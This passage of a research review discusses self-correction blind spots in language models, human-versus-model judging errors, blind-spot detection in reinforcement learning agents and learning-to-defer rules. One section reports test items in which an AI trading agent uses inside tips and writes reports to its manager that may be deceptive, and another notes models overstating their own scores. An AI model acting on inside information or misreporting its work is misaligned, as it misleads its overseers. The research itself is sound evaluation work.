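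An error in the user's message also gives the model a fresh turn in which to respond, and Tsui notes that the design cannot separate this from the effect of the speaker label. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the two. They left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some versions they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. Models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often in these versions, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never rejected the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning but rejected 87% of the same claims when they appeared as memories.

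Repeating a claim makes it more conspicuous, regardless of who said it. To check for this, the researchers tested one model with the repeated claim set off by plain brackets and tags, and found that both the visible boundary and the speaker label contributed. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so relabelling mainly exposed errors and did little to improve the final answers. Exposing those errors still matters to a human reviewer, who may otherwise read a correct answer that follows a mistake the model never retracted.

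Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In several datasets used to train ordinary assistants, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a change of mind. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers tend to hand in the polished version. Training on these answers gives a model plenty of examples of correcting other people's mistakes, but hardly any of a writer stopping halfway through and going back.

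An experiment on the internal activity of two small models supports the idea that the speaker label matters. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activity when the error was its own and when it was the user's, then subtracted this average while the model processed its own error. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems from 2% to 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. The model still did much better when the error really came from the user (65%), so the label seems to be only part of the cause.

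### Remedies, and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to add the word "Wait" after the model's wrong answer and let it continue. In Tsui's tests, this cut the blind spot by 89% on average. On the school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that models achieved when the error was the user's. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model change a right answer. Research summarised in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that attempts at self-correction sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones.

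Training can also help. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The measure is a ratio that compares accuracy on the model's own errors with accuracy on users' errors, so part of the change came from the model getting worse at correcting users on two of the three sets of questions. Most of it came from the model getting better at correcting itself. On school mathematics, accuracy with its own errors rose from 2% to 36%, while accuracy with users' errors fell from 65% to 56%.

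Training models on planted errors has been less successful. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and trained the models to recognise and correct them. The skill carried over poorly to the models' own errors, and a model that noticed one often repeated it. Tsui's training examples came from reasoning models, not planted errors, which may be why they worked better. But Tsui tested the result on planted errors, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

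*Cross-Context Review* proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like somebody else's. The paper suggests that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, but it did not measure the blind spot directly.

Hills recommends asking a model "could you be wrong?", a question that psychologists already use on people. In one demonstration, he asked ChatGPT to assign each of 14 words to Sara or John. It gave Sara "home", "children" and the other family words, and John "career", "salary" and the other work words. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In a second demonstration, it answered a medical question about a disorder of an organ that doesn't exist, and didn't point out that the disorder seemed to be fictional until Hills asked the follow-up question. In a third, it explained the "too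 much choice" effect, the idea that people are less satisfied when they have more options. It didn't mention until asked that a large meta-analysis had found an average effect of almost zero.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, so the model reliably had relevant knowledge that its first answer left out. But all three demonstrations start from a flawed answer, and he did not measure accuracy. A model that replies "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would pass them and still be useless for deciding which answers to recheck.

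How well a model criticises its own reasoning is a poor guide to how much you should trust its next answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, researchers asked six models to guess an author's age, told them the true answer after each guess, and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 used some form of the word "stereotype". In the passages the researchers read, the word usually referred to the model's own reasoning. Yet in separate sessions DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The model could not carry a lesson from one session to another, so the finding doesn't show that it would repeat a mistake immediately after admitting it.

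### How newer models do

Reasoning models had small self-correction blind spots in Tsui's tests, and some had negative ones, meaning they recovered slightly better from their own errors than from a user's. Chen and colleagues found something similar in the two reasoning models they tested, which rejected 77% and 53% of the wrong claims in their own reasoning before any relabelling. The leading models of 2026 reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure probably describes an older kind of model. But neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

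Better models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that strong models avoid shallow errors, so their remaining errors are mostly deep. This is still a hypothesis, based on a comparison of three models, one of which was the old GPT-3.5.

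Current models still overestimate their own work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its completed attempt and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Models could also see how their work had scored on practice cases. When the hidden cases differed from these by design, the forecasts accounted for only 27% of the resulting drop in score. Each model made its forecast in a separate call after finishing the work, but this separation did not remove the overconfidence.

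FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (2026) measured how often AI agents ask what they might be missing. It examined the written reasoning behind agents' forecasts on 1,367 questions. FutureSearch had an AI agent rank ten habits of good human forecasters, drawn from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, by how prominent they were in each piece of reasoning. Three of the habits concern the limits of the forecaster's own view. The table shows how often each of these three ranked in the top three.

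| Agent | Ways the forecast could fail | How others might read the evidence | Wildcards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's best agent | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 7% |

For example, the best agent gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary funding law, then listed three ways this forecast could be wrong, starting with a shutdown that lasted for months. Congress passed the law.

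The best agent was also the most accurate forecaster of the four, but FutureSearch does not claim that these habits were the reason. The agent's reasoning comes in sections with headings such as "Strongest Arguments for No", and an agent required to fill in such a section will look self-critical whether or not this changes its forecast. The sums may also count some forecasts twice, since two of these habits can both be among the top three. A good test would compare the accuracy of one agent's forecasts with and without the step of looking for its own mistakes.

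### Where people and Sonnet disagreed

The experiments so far mostly test one side at a time. Shi and colleagues also examined the kinds of case on which their human committees and Sonnet disagreed. The patterns are especially clear for the household-robot questions and for a group of deception questions about an AI trading agent. The agent has received inside information about a company, and the judge decides whether the agent's report to its manager is deceptive.

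| Type of case | Only the people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe robot tasks | 48 | 2 |
| Safe robot tasks | 1 | 15 |
| Honest trading reports | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive trading reports | 0 | 4 |

The robot figures cover short tasks with specific objects and actions. People look far better at spotting danger, but they also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. In 63 of the 66 disagreements, people refused and Sonnet accepted. Much of the difference could therefore come from people refusing at a lower level of suspected danger, rather than knowing more about what is dangerous. Still, their caution helped overall on these tasks, since it prevented 48 errors and caused 15.

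Sonnet often gave no sign that it might be wrong. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks where people could have corrected it, it gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, which fits the definition of a blind spot well.

On the trading reports, Sonnet called the report deceptive in 35 of the 37 disagreements and was wrong in 31 of them. In one report, the agent mentioned the tips it had received about a merger and wrote that it had not acted "directly" on them but had considered the possibility. Three people judged the report honest, which matches the answer key, because the report discloses the tips. Sonnet and Gemini called it deceptive. A strict reader might side with the models, since the agent did buy the shares after repeated tips. Some of the human advantage therefore depends on how the key defines deception.

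Always taking the people's answer when they disagreed with Sonnet about a trading report would correct 31 errors and introduce 6. But four of those six would be deceptive reports that the people missed, and missing one may do more harm than several false alarms, so the error counts alone aren't enough to decide who should have the final say.

These patterns also depend on the model. On the unsafe robot tasks, people beat Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 20 cases to 8, a much smaller margin than against Sonnet. On the safe tasks, Gemini led by 14 to 13. A rule such as "people are better at spotting unsafe tasks" may therefore need rechecking with every new model.

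In a third task, people and Sonnet judged which of two AI replies a user had preferred. When they disagreed about nearly identical replies, people were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. When they disagreed about other pairs, Sonnet was right 75 times and people 28 times. This could mean that people notice small differences of tone that Sonnet misses. However, the user had seen the whole conversation, while neither Sonnet nor the people judging had.

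### A pattern that comes partly from the answer format

The questions about culture show how a test's format can create what looks like a human strength. Each question has several possible answers, and the judge marks each one true or false. The instructions allow more than one to be true, but in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions (93%) exactly one is.

When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people won the disagreements by 96 to 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet won by 133 to 20. So few questions on this test have two true answers that a judge who marks two is almost certain to be wrong. The first group is therefore made up of questions that Sonnet nearly always got wrong, so people's lead there doesn't show that they understand cultural questions with several plausible answers better than Sonnet does.

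Suppose a question asks what guests usually bring to dinner in some country, and both flowers and sweets are common. Sonnet marks both as true. A person who is used to multiple-choice tests picks the likelier one, flowers, and matches the answer key. She may know no more about the country than Sonnet does, but she has guessed correctly how the test works. Telling Sonnet that there is usually one true answer might remove much of her advantage, though Shi and colleagues did not report trying this. Her habit of picking one answer might be a disadvantage outside the test, where two customs can both be common.

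The pattern can still help decide whose answer to use on this test, but it isn't good evidence about who knows more about culture.

### What both sides miss

Passing control between the committees and Sonnet cannot help with the 22.0% of questions that both got wrong. On the questions set aside for testing, that share was about 40% for the reasoning puzzles, 39% for judging whether an AI's message is deceptive, 30% for guessing which reply a user preferred, and 9% for factual questions that call for a web search.

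The deception questions are the most worrying. The committees and Sonnet agreed on about 70% of them, but they were both right on 32.0% of the questions and both wrong on 38.5%. Anyone who treated their agreement as confirmation would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because a correct answer that contradicts the key counts as an error. Up to 10% of the key is wrong, so the true share of shared errors could be noticeably lower than 22%.

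Other shared errors arise because both sides lack the same information. In one question, judges had to pick which of two replies a user had preferred. The preferred reply ended by asking about a movie, which probably made sense to the user, who had seen the earlier conversation. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the other reply. Three people working alone chose the right one, but each was only 50% confident, and any judge who could not see the earlier messages was partly guessing. Showing the judges those messages would help more than changing which judge decides.

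People and models can also share a bias because the models learned from people. Hills describes research by Bai and colleagues, who expected language models to pick up hidden stereotypes from human writing and found them in most of the models they tested. A reviewer who also associates Sara with home and John with the office may see nothing odd in ChatGPT's list. Tsui likewise argues that models inherited their self-correction blind spot from people's preference for polished answers.

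Finally, both sides may be looking for the same narrow thing. A program trained only to mark lung nodules cannot report an image of a gorilla in the scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules did not report it either. Passing the scan between the program and the radiologist would probably not reveal the gorilla. A colleague told only to look for anything strange would have a much better chance of finding it.

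## Can a system learn where it and its human partner are blind?

The researchers who compared people with Sonnet could sort the errors into types because they had an answer key. A self-driving car that encounters an ambulance for the first time has no such key, and its confidence gives no warning. Ramya Ramakrishnan, Ece Kamar, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft Research studied whether such a system could learn where it is likely to go wrong by comparing its choices with a person's. At first they assumed the person was always right.

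### Learning from a reliable person

In the 2018 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered an agent, here a program that learns by trial and error in a simulator which actions bring the most reward. Situations that differ in the real world can look identical to the agent, as in the ambulance example. An observation is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that match it.

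Retraining the agent would not solve this. Suppose an ambulance and a large white van look the same to the car. If it learns to pull over for one, it will pull over for the other too. But it can learn to ask for help when it sees a large white vehicle. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can see, such as size or colour, and the researchers assume they do.

The agent can learn from corrections, where a person watches it and steps in when it is about to do something unacceptable. It can also learn from demonstrations, where the person does the task and the agent records where it would have acted differently. Both can mislead it. The person may not step in as the car drives past ten large white vehicles, but the eleventh may be an ambulance. If the person overtakes a truck that the car would have followed, both choices may be fine. The researchers therefore use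 a statistical method, the Dawid-Skene algorithm, to estimate how common blind spots are and how often the resulting labels are misleading. A classifier then extends the results to situations the agent has not visited.

The researchers tested this on two simple video games, with a second program standing in for the person. In one game, a version of Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high is dangerous near copper pipes but not near steel ones, and the agent cannot tell the two kinds of pipe apart. The table shows the results when the simulated person is lenient, objecting only to serious mistakes.

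| Agent | Reward | How often it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, then had its differences reviewed | −373 | 5% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

The agent did worst when the helper reviewed each difference between their actions, even though this gave the agent extra information. The helper judged the agent's early moves acceptable, so the agent stopped asking for help with those moves. It then flew high, into situations that the demonstrations had never covered. Expert demonstrations give little information about dangerous situations because experts avoid them.

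Corrections have a similar gap, because a careful supervisor steps in before the agent reaches the worst situations. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) filled this gap in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* by having the agent learn how one situation leads to another. When the supervisor objects to an action, the agent also marks the situations that would probably have followed. This raised its reward in both games without letting it enter the dangerous situations.

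The 2020 paper also tested an imperfect demonstrator, who picked at random among acceptable actions. In the other game, which involves catching falling fruit, this improved how accurately the algorithm separated safe situations from blind spots, from 48% to 93%. The perfect demonstrator had agreed with the agent completely in some safe situations and only partly in others, and the algorithm had treated that difference as the boundary between safe situations and blind spots. In every situation, the imperfect demonstrator differed from the agent some of the time, so the algorithm no longer made this mistake.

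Yet the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent asked for help about half as often. When the agent's own training was imperfect too, the reward was 18, still well below 45. The researchers got better results when they used a perfect demonstrator for a third of the demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots were, and the imperfect one for the rest, to locate them. To act well, an agent therefore needs a good estimate of how common blind spots are as well as knowledge of where they are.

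### When the person can be wrong too

In the 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues modelled the person as having blind spots too. The agent has trained in its simulator, and the person demonstrates the task only in settings where she is comfortable. The real world contains both kinds of setting, and neither the agent nor the person has practised in all of it.

Formally, a state (a full description of the situation) is a blind spot for the system or the human if the action that side takes is worth less in the long run than the best action by more than a tolerance, ε. Suppose an ambulance is approaching from behind, and pulling over is worth 50, changing lanes 45, and driving on −40. If ε is 20, this state is a blind spot for a driver who carries on, losing 90, but not for one who changes lanes, losing only 5. Because the definition uses long-run value, a state can also be a blind spot if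 the action taken there seems harmless but leads to a crash ten seconds later.

Nobody can apply this definition directly, because the true values for the real world are unknown and the agent cannot inspect how the person makes decisions. The algorithm has to work from indirect evidence, in two steps.

### Step one: what does the person notice that the agent ignores?

The agent starts by copying the person. It fits a simple model, a logistic regression, to predict her actions from everything its sensors register. Features that don't help predict her actions get a weight of zero, and the agent drops them. For example, if she drives the same way past green trees and red trees, the agent drops tree colour.

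Some of the remaining features may duplicate what the agent already uses. For example, the person may judge the distance to the car ahead by eye, while the agent measures it with a proximity sensor. The agent therefore removes her extra features one at a time and refits the model. If the model predicts her actions just as well without a feature, that feature stays out. The agent repeats this until removing any remaining feature makes the predictions worse. The presence of an ambulance should stay in the model, because nothing else explains why she pulled over.

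### Step two: whose blind spot is it?

The agent next labels the states it has data on. In the simulator, it assumes its own policy is optimal, so it uses its value estimates to judge what its model of the person would do. It has no such estimates for the demonstrations, so there it relies on mismatches between the person's actions and its own.

| Source of the state | What the agent finds | Label for the agent | Label for the person |
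|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Her predicted action is about as good as its own | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | Her predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstration | They choose the same action | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration | They differ, and a feature it had ignored is present | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstration | They differ, and no such feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |

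The last row mostly covers random slips, which are not blind spots under the formal definition. Labelling them this way teaches the system to prefer the agent when neither side has a systematic problem.

The agent can generate as many simulator states as it needs, but demonstrations are scarce, so pooling the labels directly would be misleading. Suppose it has 10,000 simulator states, 20% of which look like human blind spots, and 500 demonstration states, 40% of which look like agent blind spots. The pooled labels would include 2,000 human blind spots and 200 agent ones, so the person would seem to be blind ten times as often as the agent.

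To correct this, the algorithm assumes that the simulator contains only human blind spots and states where both sides are safe, and that the demonstrations contain only agent blind spots and states where both are safe. Let *h*, *a* and *n* be the real-world shares of human blind spots, agent blind spots and states that are neither. Then

h / (h + n) = 0.20

a / (a + n) = 0.40

h + a + n = 1.

The first equation gives h = n/4, and the second gives a = 2n/3. Substituting both into the third gives n × (1 + 1/4 + 2/3) = 1, so n = 12/23. The estimated shares are about 13% human blind spots, 35% agent blind spots and 52% neither. By this estimate, the agent is blind nearly three times as often as the person, the reverse of what the pooled counts suggested.

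The algorithm resamples its labelled states to match these shares and trains two classifiers. One estimates the probability that a state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other does the same for the person. The side with the lower probability takes control, and the agent acts if the two are equal. Near an ambulance, the estimates might be 80% for the agent and 10% for the person, so the person would drive. This rule treats all blind spots as equally harmful, whereas a more general one would also weigh the harm each error could do.

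### The two tests

The first test was another game of catching fruit. The agent had trained on red and blue fruits of a single size, so it ignored size. The simulated person had seen only blue fruits, in two sizes, so she ignored colour. In the real version of the game, large blue fruits were the agent's blind spot and small red ones were the person's. The second test was simulated driving on a three-lane highway, where the agent was blind to ambulances and the person was blind to trucks.

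In both tasks, the learned handoff earned far more reward than the agent or the person acting alone, and nearly as much as an "optimal handoff". For that benchmark, the researchers trained a separate controller to choose between the two sides at every step. They trained it in the real version of each task, with full access to rewards that were not available to the learned method.

On the highway, the achievable reward fell as ambulances became more common. Even a system that recognises every blind spot can do poorly when so many ambulances are nearby that neither driver has a safe move.

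The researchers also tested whether irrelevant differences would mislead the system. The trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. A version that skipped the first step and kept every feature treated red trees as a sign of an agent blind spot. Every real state had red trees, so this version always gave the person control and did no better than she did alone. The full method learned to ignore the trees once it had enough demonstrations. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar situations would probably have made the same mistake as the version that kept every feature.

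In a final test, the simulated driver also made random errors outside her blind spots. The learned method lost some reward but still beat the "optimal" handoff, which trusted her too often because its controller had trained with a driver who made no random errors. The learned method gave the agent more control where both agent and driver seemed safe, so her random errors affected it less.

### What the 2019 method takes for granted

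The method can learn about ambulances only if the agent's sensors register something that correlates with them. In the paper's example, a feature picks up 30% of ambulances, so the system could hand over control for those but could not recognise the other 70%. Someone must also supply the list of features, which is easy in a game with a few dozen but harder for modern neural networks, which work from raw images or text.

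The simulated person is a more serious weakness. It is a program that learned to drive where there were no trucks, so it is blind to trucks for the same reason that the agent is blind to ambulances. The agent's copy of this program is also based only on driving without trucks, so it ignores them too and predicts the program's mistakes well. A real driver who avoids trucks knows what they are. She might drive too cautiously near them, or drive well but hate it, and the agent could not learn which from demonstrations on roads without trucks.

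The method also assumes the person is right about every feature that the agent ignores. Suppose she always brakes at billboards, for no good reason. Billboards help to predict her actions, so the first step keeps them, and each time she brakes, the algorithm records a blind spot for the agent. It would then hand her control at billboards, where she drives badly.

Finally, the equations don't account for joint blind spots. If both sides make the same mistake in a demonstration, their actions match and the algorithm labels the state safe. In the fruit game, a large red fruit would probably fool both players. Joint errors are too common to ignore. In Shi and colleagues' study, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions.

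### Finding the blind spots of real people

The 2020 paper left tests with real users to future work, and *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) included some. Participants in a mock kitchen studied three recipes for two minutes and then made 25 dishes from memory, with a short refresher after every five. Nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar, so people consistently mixed them up. They also forgot ingredients and made other slips.

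The program tries to infer a person's blind spot from her errors. For each set of ingredients she might be unable to identify, it calculates how likely her choices would be if she had that blind spot and also sometimes made random errors. Participants made errors in about 24% of their actions, but the salt and sugar accounted for only 7 of those percentage points. Even so, the program identified the exact blind spot about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a random guess among the 470 possibilities.

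The program had to allow for random slips. When the researchers fixed the slip rate at 1%, it did very poorly because it treated each forgotten ingredient as another blind spot. A person who watches a colleague make many mistakes could easily mistake slips for blind spots too.

However, the program was given the location of every ingredient, the right actions, and the time of each error. The participants may also have realised that they were guessing between two identical ingredients, and so had some warning that they could be wrong. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a program can separate systematic errors from slips than that it can find something people don't know about themselves.

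### Finding failure regions without a fixed list of features

Newer work on AI systems relies less on a list of features. It often looks for "error slices", which are sets of similar inputs on which a model does badly. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that some earlier methods find these slices in a model's internal representation without explaining what their members have in common. Others, such as Domino, describe the slices in words. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with words by having a language model suggest patterns of failure, which a second model that handles both images and text then checks against particular parts of the images.

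These searches can find hundreds of thousands of failures. *FailureAtlas* (2025) explored combinations of objects and attributes that people might ask an image generator to draw. It recorded 247,430 error slices, or combinations the generator failed on, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo, a more robust model. SDXL Turbo's count is higher because the search stops extending a combination once the generator fails on it, so the search could explore more than twice as many combinations with SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo failed on 42% of the combinations explored, compared with 56% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

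*ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically generates questions that expose language models' errors, then clusters those errors. Models with higher error rates tended to have more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), so weaker models seem to fail in more kinds of ways. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) classifies the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets. Two of the error types it describes as underexplored are leaving out required details and misreading the question.

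All these methods need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which the 2019 method did not, and they identify only the AI's failures. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues account for the person again in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm finds regions of the data and describes in plain language how a person should work with the AI in each one, including when to ignore it.

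### Partners the system has never met

The 2019 method learns about one person, so a new partner would have to provide new demonstrations. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) is designed to avoid most of that work by sorting people into types. The system collects labels from many people, groups those who make similar mistakes, and trains a separate AI model for each group. For example, one group might confuse horses with deer, and another trucks with cars.

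A new user first labels a small set of examples with known answers, such as 200 pictures for a task with ten categories. The system assigns her to the group whose mistakes are most like hers and pairs her with that group's model. It accepts her only if the underlying AI was more accurate than she was on those examples, because the system can make near-perfect experts less accurate. In one medical dataset, it lowered an expert's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.3%.

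From then on, the model sees both the picture and the user's label and gives the final answer. Unlike a handoff, this can produce an answer that neither the person nor the AI would have given alone. The method can therefore correct some joint errors, which the 2019 method excluded.

In the largest test, the researchers built the groups from one set of people and tried the system on 2,022 others who had labelled everyday pictures. Every one of them improved, and their average accuracy rose from 94.0% to 99.3%. The AI alone would have scored 97.1%. Always picking the correct answer when either the person or the AI gave it would have scored 99.8%.

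These figures are probably too optimistic, because Pitawela and colleagues simulated the new users' labels. They estimated how often each person confused one category with another, then drew errors at random at those rates. A simulated user who mislabels 5% of deer as horses is as likely to do so on a clear photograph as on a blurred one. Real people would fail more on the blurred ones, which are also harder for the AI. In this test, the person and the AI were both wrong on 0.22% of cases, compared with the 0.17% expected if their errors had been completely independent. In Shi and colleagues' study, where real people answered, the overlap was far larger than independence would predict.

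It is also unclear how much the groups contribute. Pitawela and colleagues report that using a single model for everyone lowered the 2,022 users' accuracy to 91.1%, below what they achieved alone. But they also report that this model made only 0.6% of users' correct labels wrong, which could have lowered accuracy by at most about 0.6 points, less than the reported drop. The two figures can't both be right. New users also have to resemble the people in the training data, so the system can't help someone who makes a new kind of mistake.

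### Partners who change

Even a partner the system knows well can become more or less reliable during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Most systems that learn when to defer to a person assume that the person's reliability stays fixed.

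Mou and colleagues give the system a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right and how far she is into the work session. They simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell as it had for three real annotators, and the new system scored 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than one that ignored time. Gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

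Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about an annotator's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when her accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added only about 0.6 points even for the annotator with the steepest decline. The system learns whether an annotator was right only on cases it gives her. If it stops giving her cases because she seems tired, it cannot detect that she has recovered after lunch, so the researchers suggest occasionally giving her one to test her accuracy.

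This method relaxes the assumption of a fixed partner, but in these experiments the simulated person's accuracy varied only with the time, not with the case, so she had no blind spots. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that does learn during use which of several partners suits which case. In a test with human picture labels, the method sent pictures to the more suitable partners instead of spreading them evenly. The partners were three pooled groups of annotators, with extra errors added, so this too is some way from learning about one real colleague.

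All these partner models deal with separate cases, such as one picture or one scan. An AI agent that writes code or makes purchases takes many connected steps, and people may notice an error only much later. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that older rules for transferring control could be adapted to such agents. The models behind those rules would have to account for uncertain results from the agent's tools, irreversible actions, limits on the agent's permissions, and people who are unavailable when the agent needs them.

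## How should a system decide who answers?

A system with a rough estimate of where people and AI each go wrong still needs a rule for choosing between them. Asking a person takes time and money, so a slightly better chance of a right answer isn't enough to justify it.

### The deferral rule

For a single case, let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *h* the probability that the person is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of asking her. Then

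expected cost of using the AI's answer = L × (1 − a)

expected cost of asking the person = L × (1 − h) + c.

Asking her costs less when

L × (h − a) > c.

The system should pass the case to a person when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of asking. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) applies the same accounting to several experts. It adds each expert's fee to the expected cost of that expert's errors, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest total.

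For example, an insurer might use AI to read handwritten claim forms. A misread form costs £100 to correct, and a clerk's time costs £5 per form. Asking the clerk saves money only if her chance of reading the form correctly is more than five percentage points higher than the AI's.

| Type of form | AI right | Clerk right | Value of the clerk's extra accuracy | Ask the clerk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
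| Clear print | 99% | 99% | £0 | No |
| Smudged ink | 60% | 62% | £2 | No |
| Old-fashioned handwriting | 80% | 95% | £15 | Yes |

The clerk reads smudged forms slightly better than the AI does, but not by enough to pay for her time.

When some errors are worse than others, the side that makes fewer errors can be the wrong choice. For example, a factory might check 1,000 brake discs, 20 of which are cracked. Missing a cracked disc costs £1,000, scrapping a sound one costs £20, and human inspection costs £2 per disc.

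| | Cracked discs missed | Sound discs scrapped | Cost of errors | Cost of inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 10 | £6,200 | £0 | £6,200 |
| Inspector | 2 | 40 | £2,800 | £2,000 | £4,800 |

The inspector makes 42 errors and the AI makes 16, but using her saves £1,400 because she misses fewer cracks. If a missed crack cost less than £650, using the AI would be cheaper.

### Why the AI's confidence is not enough

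Many systems use a simpler rule and ask a person whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. This rule accounts for *a* but ignores *h*, so it goes wrong when people find the same cases hard.

Suppose the insurer's AI is perfectly calibrated, so its confidence matches the second column of the table. A threshold of 70% sends the clerk only the smudged forms, and the insurer loses £3 on each. A threshold of 85% also sends her the forms in old-fashioned handwriting. No threshold can send her those alone, because the AI's confidence is lower on the smudged forms.

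Xu and colleagues found a real case of this among the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, mostly the bottom 10% from each source. On the 122 they kept for testing, the model scored 37.7% and unassisted people 28.4%, so sending people all the questions the model was unsure about would have made the results worse. But an oracle choosing between the model's answer and the people's majority answer would have scored 53.3%, so people could still have corrected some of the model's errors.

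In Shi and colleagues' study, the model's uncertainty indicated a human advantage on some tasks but not others. They looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed. When Sonnet and the human committees disagreed on these, the committees won 33 to 17 on questions about culture but lost 17 to 11 on reasoning puzzles.

A better rule needs an estimate of the person's accuracy on each case, which is hard to get. Shi and colleagues trained one estimator to predict whether the small model Qwen 3.5 9B would answer correctly, and another to predict whether a person would. The estimator for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.73, and the estimator for people had an AUROC of 0.61.

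### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that use past cases to determine whether the human or the AI should answer. Older methods let a model abstain when its confidence was low, at a fixed penalty, regardless of who would take over. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained a model to also account for the other decision-maker's errors.

Each training example needs the case, the right answer and the person's answer. An insurer with a million correctly labelled forms can therefore use only those a clerk has also read. The model learns to read the forms while it learns when to defer to a clerk, so training can focus on the forms it will handle itself.

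Ideally, training would minimise the number of errors the pair makes, plus a penalty for asking. But a neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no answers. The error count then stays the same, so training can't use it to work out which way to adjust the weights. Campagner and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the best deferral rule is computationally infeasible in general.

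Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the model one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the largest. In its simplest form, the surrogate for one training example is

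−log p(right answer) − *m* × log p(defer),

where *m* is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 if she didn't. Training lowers this number by raising the output for the right answer. If the person was right, raising the output for "defer" lowers it too.

Minimising the surrogate leads to the same decision as the deferral rule. Over many similar cases, the best possible outputs are

p(AI's best answer) = a / (1 + h)

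p(defer) = h / (1 + h).

If the AI's best answer is right 60% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time, the output for the AI's answer is 0.6/1.8 = 33% and the output for deferring is 0.8/1.8 = 44%, so the system defers. In general, it defers when the person's chance of being right, *h*, is greater than the AI's, *a*, which is the deferral rule when asking the person carries no penalty. A surrogate that leads to this rule is called consistent. Consistency guarantees the rule only as training approaches the best possible result, so a system trained on a few hundred examples may still learn a poor one.

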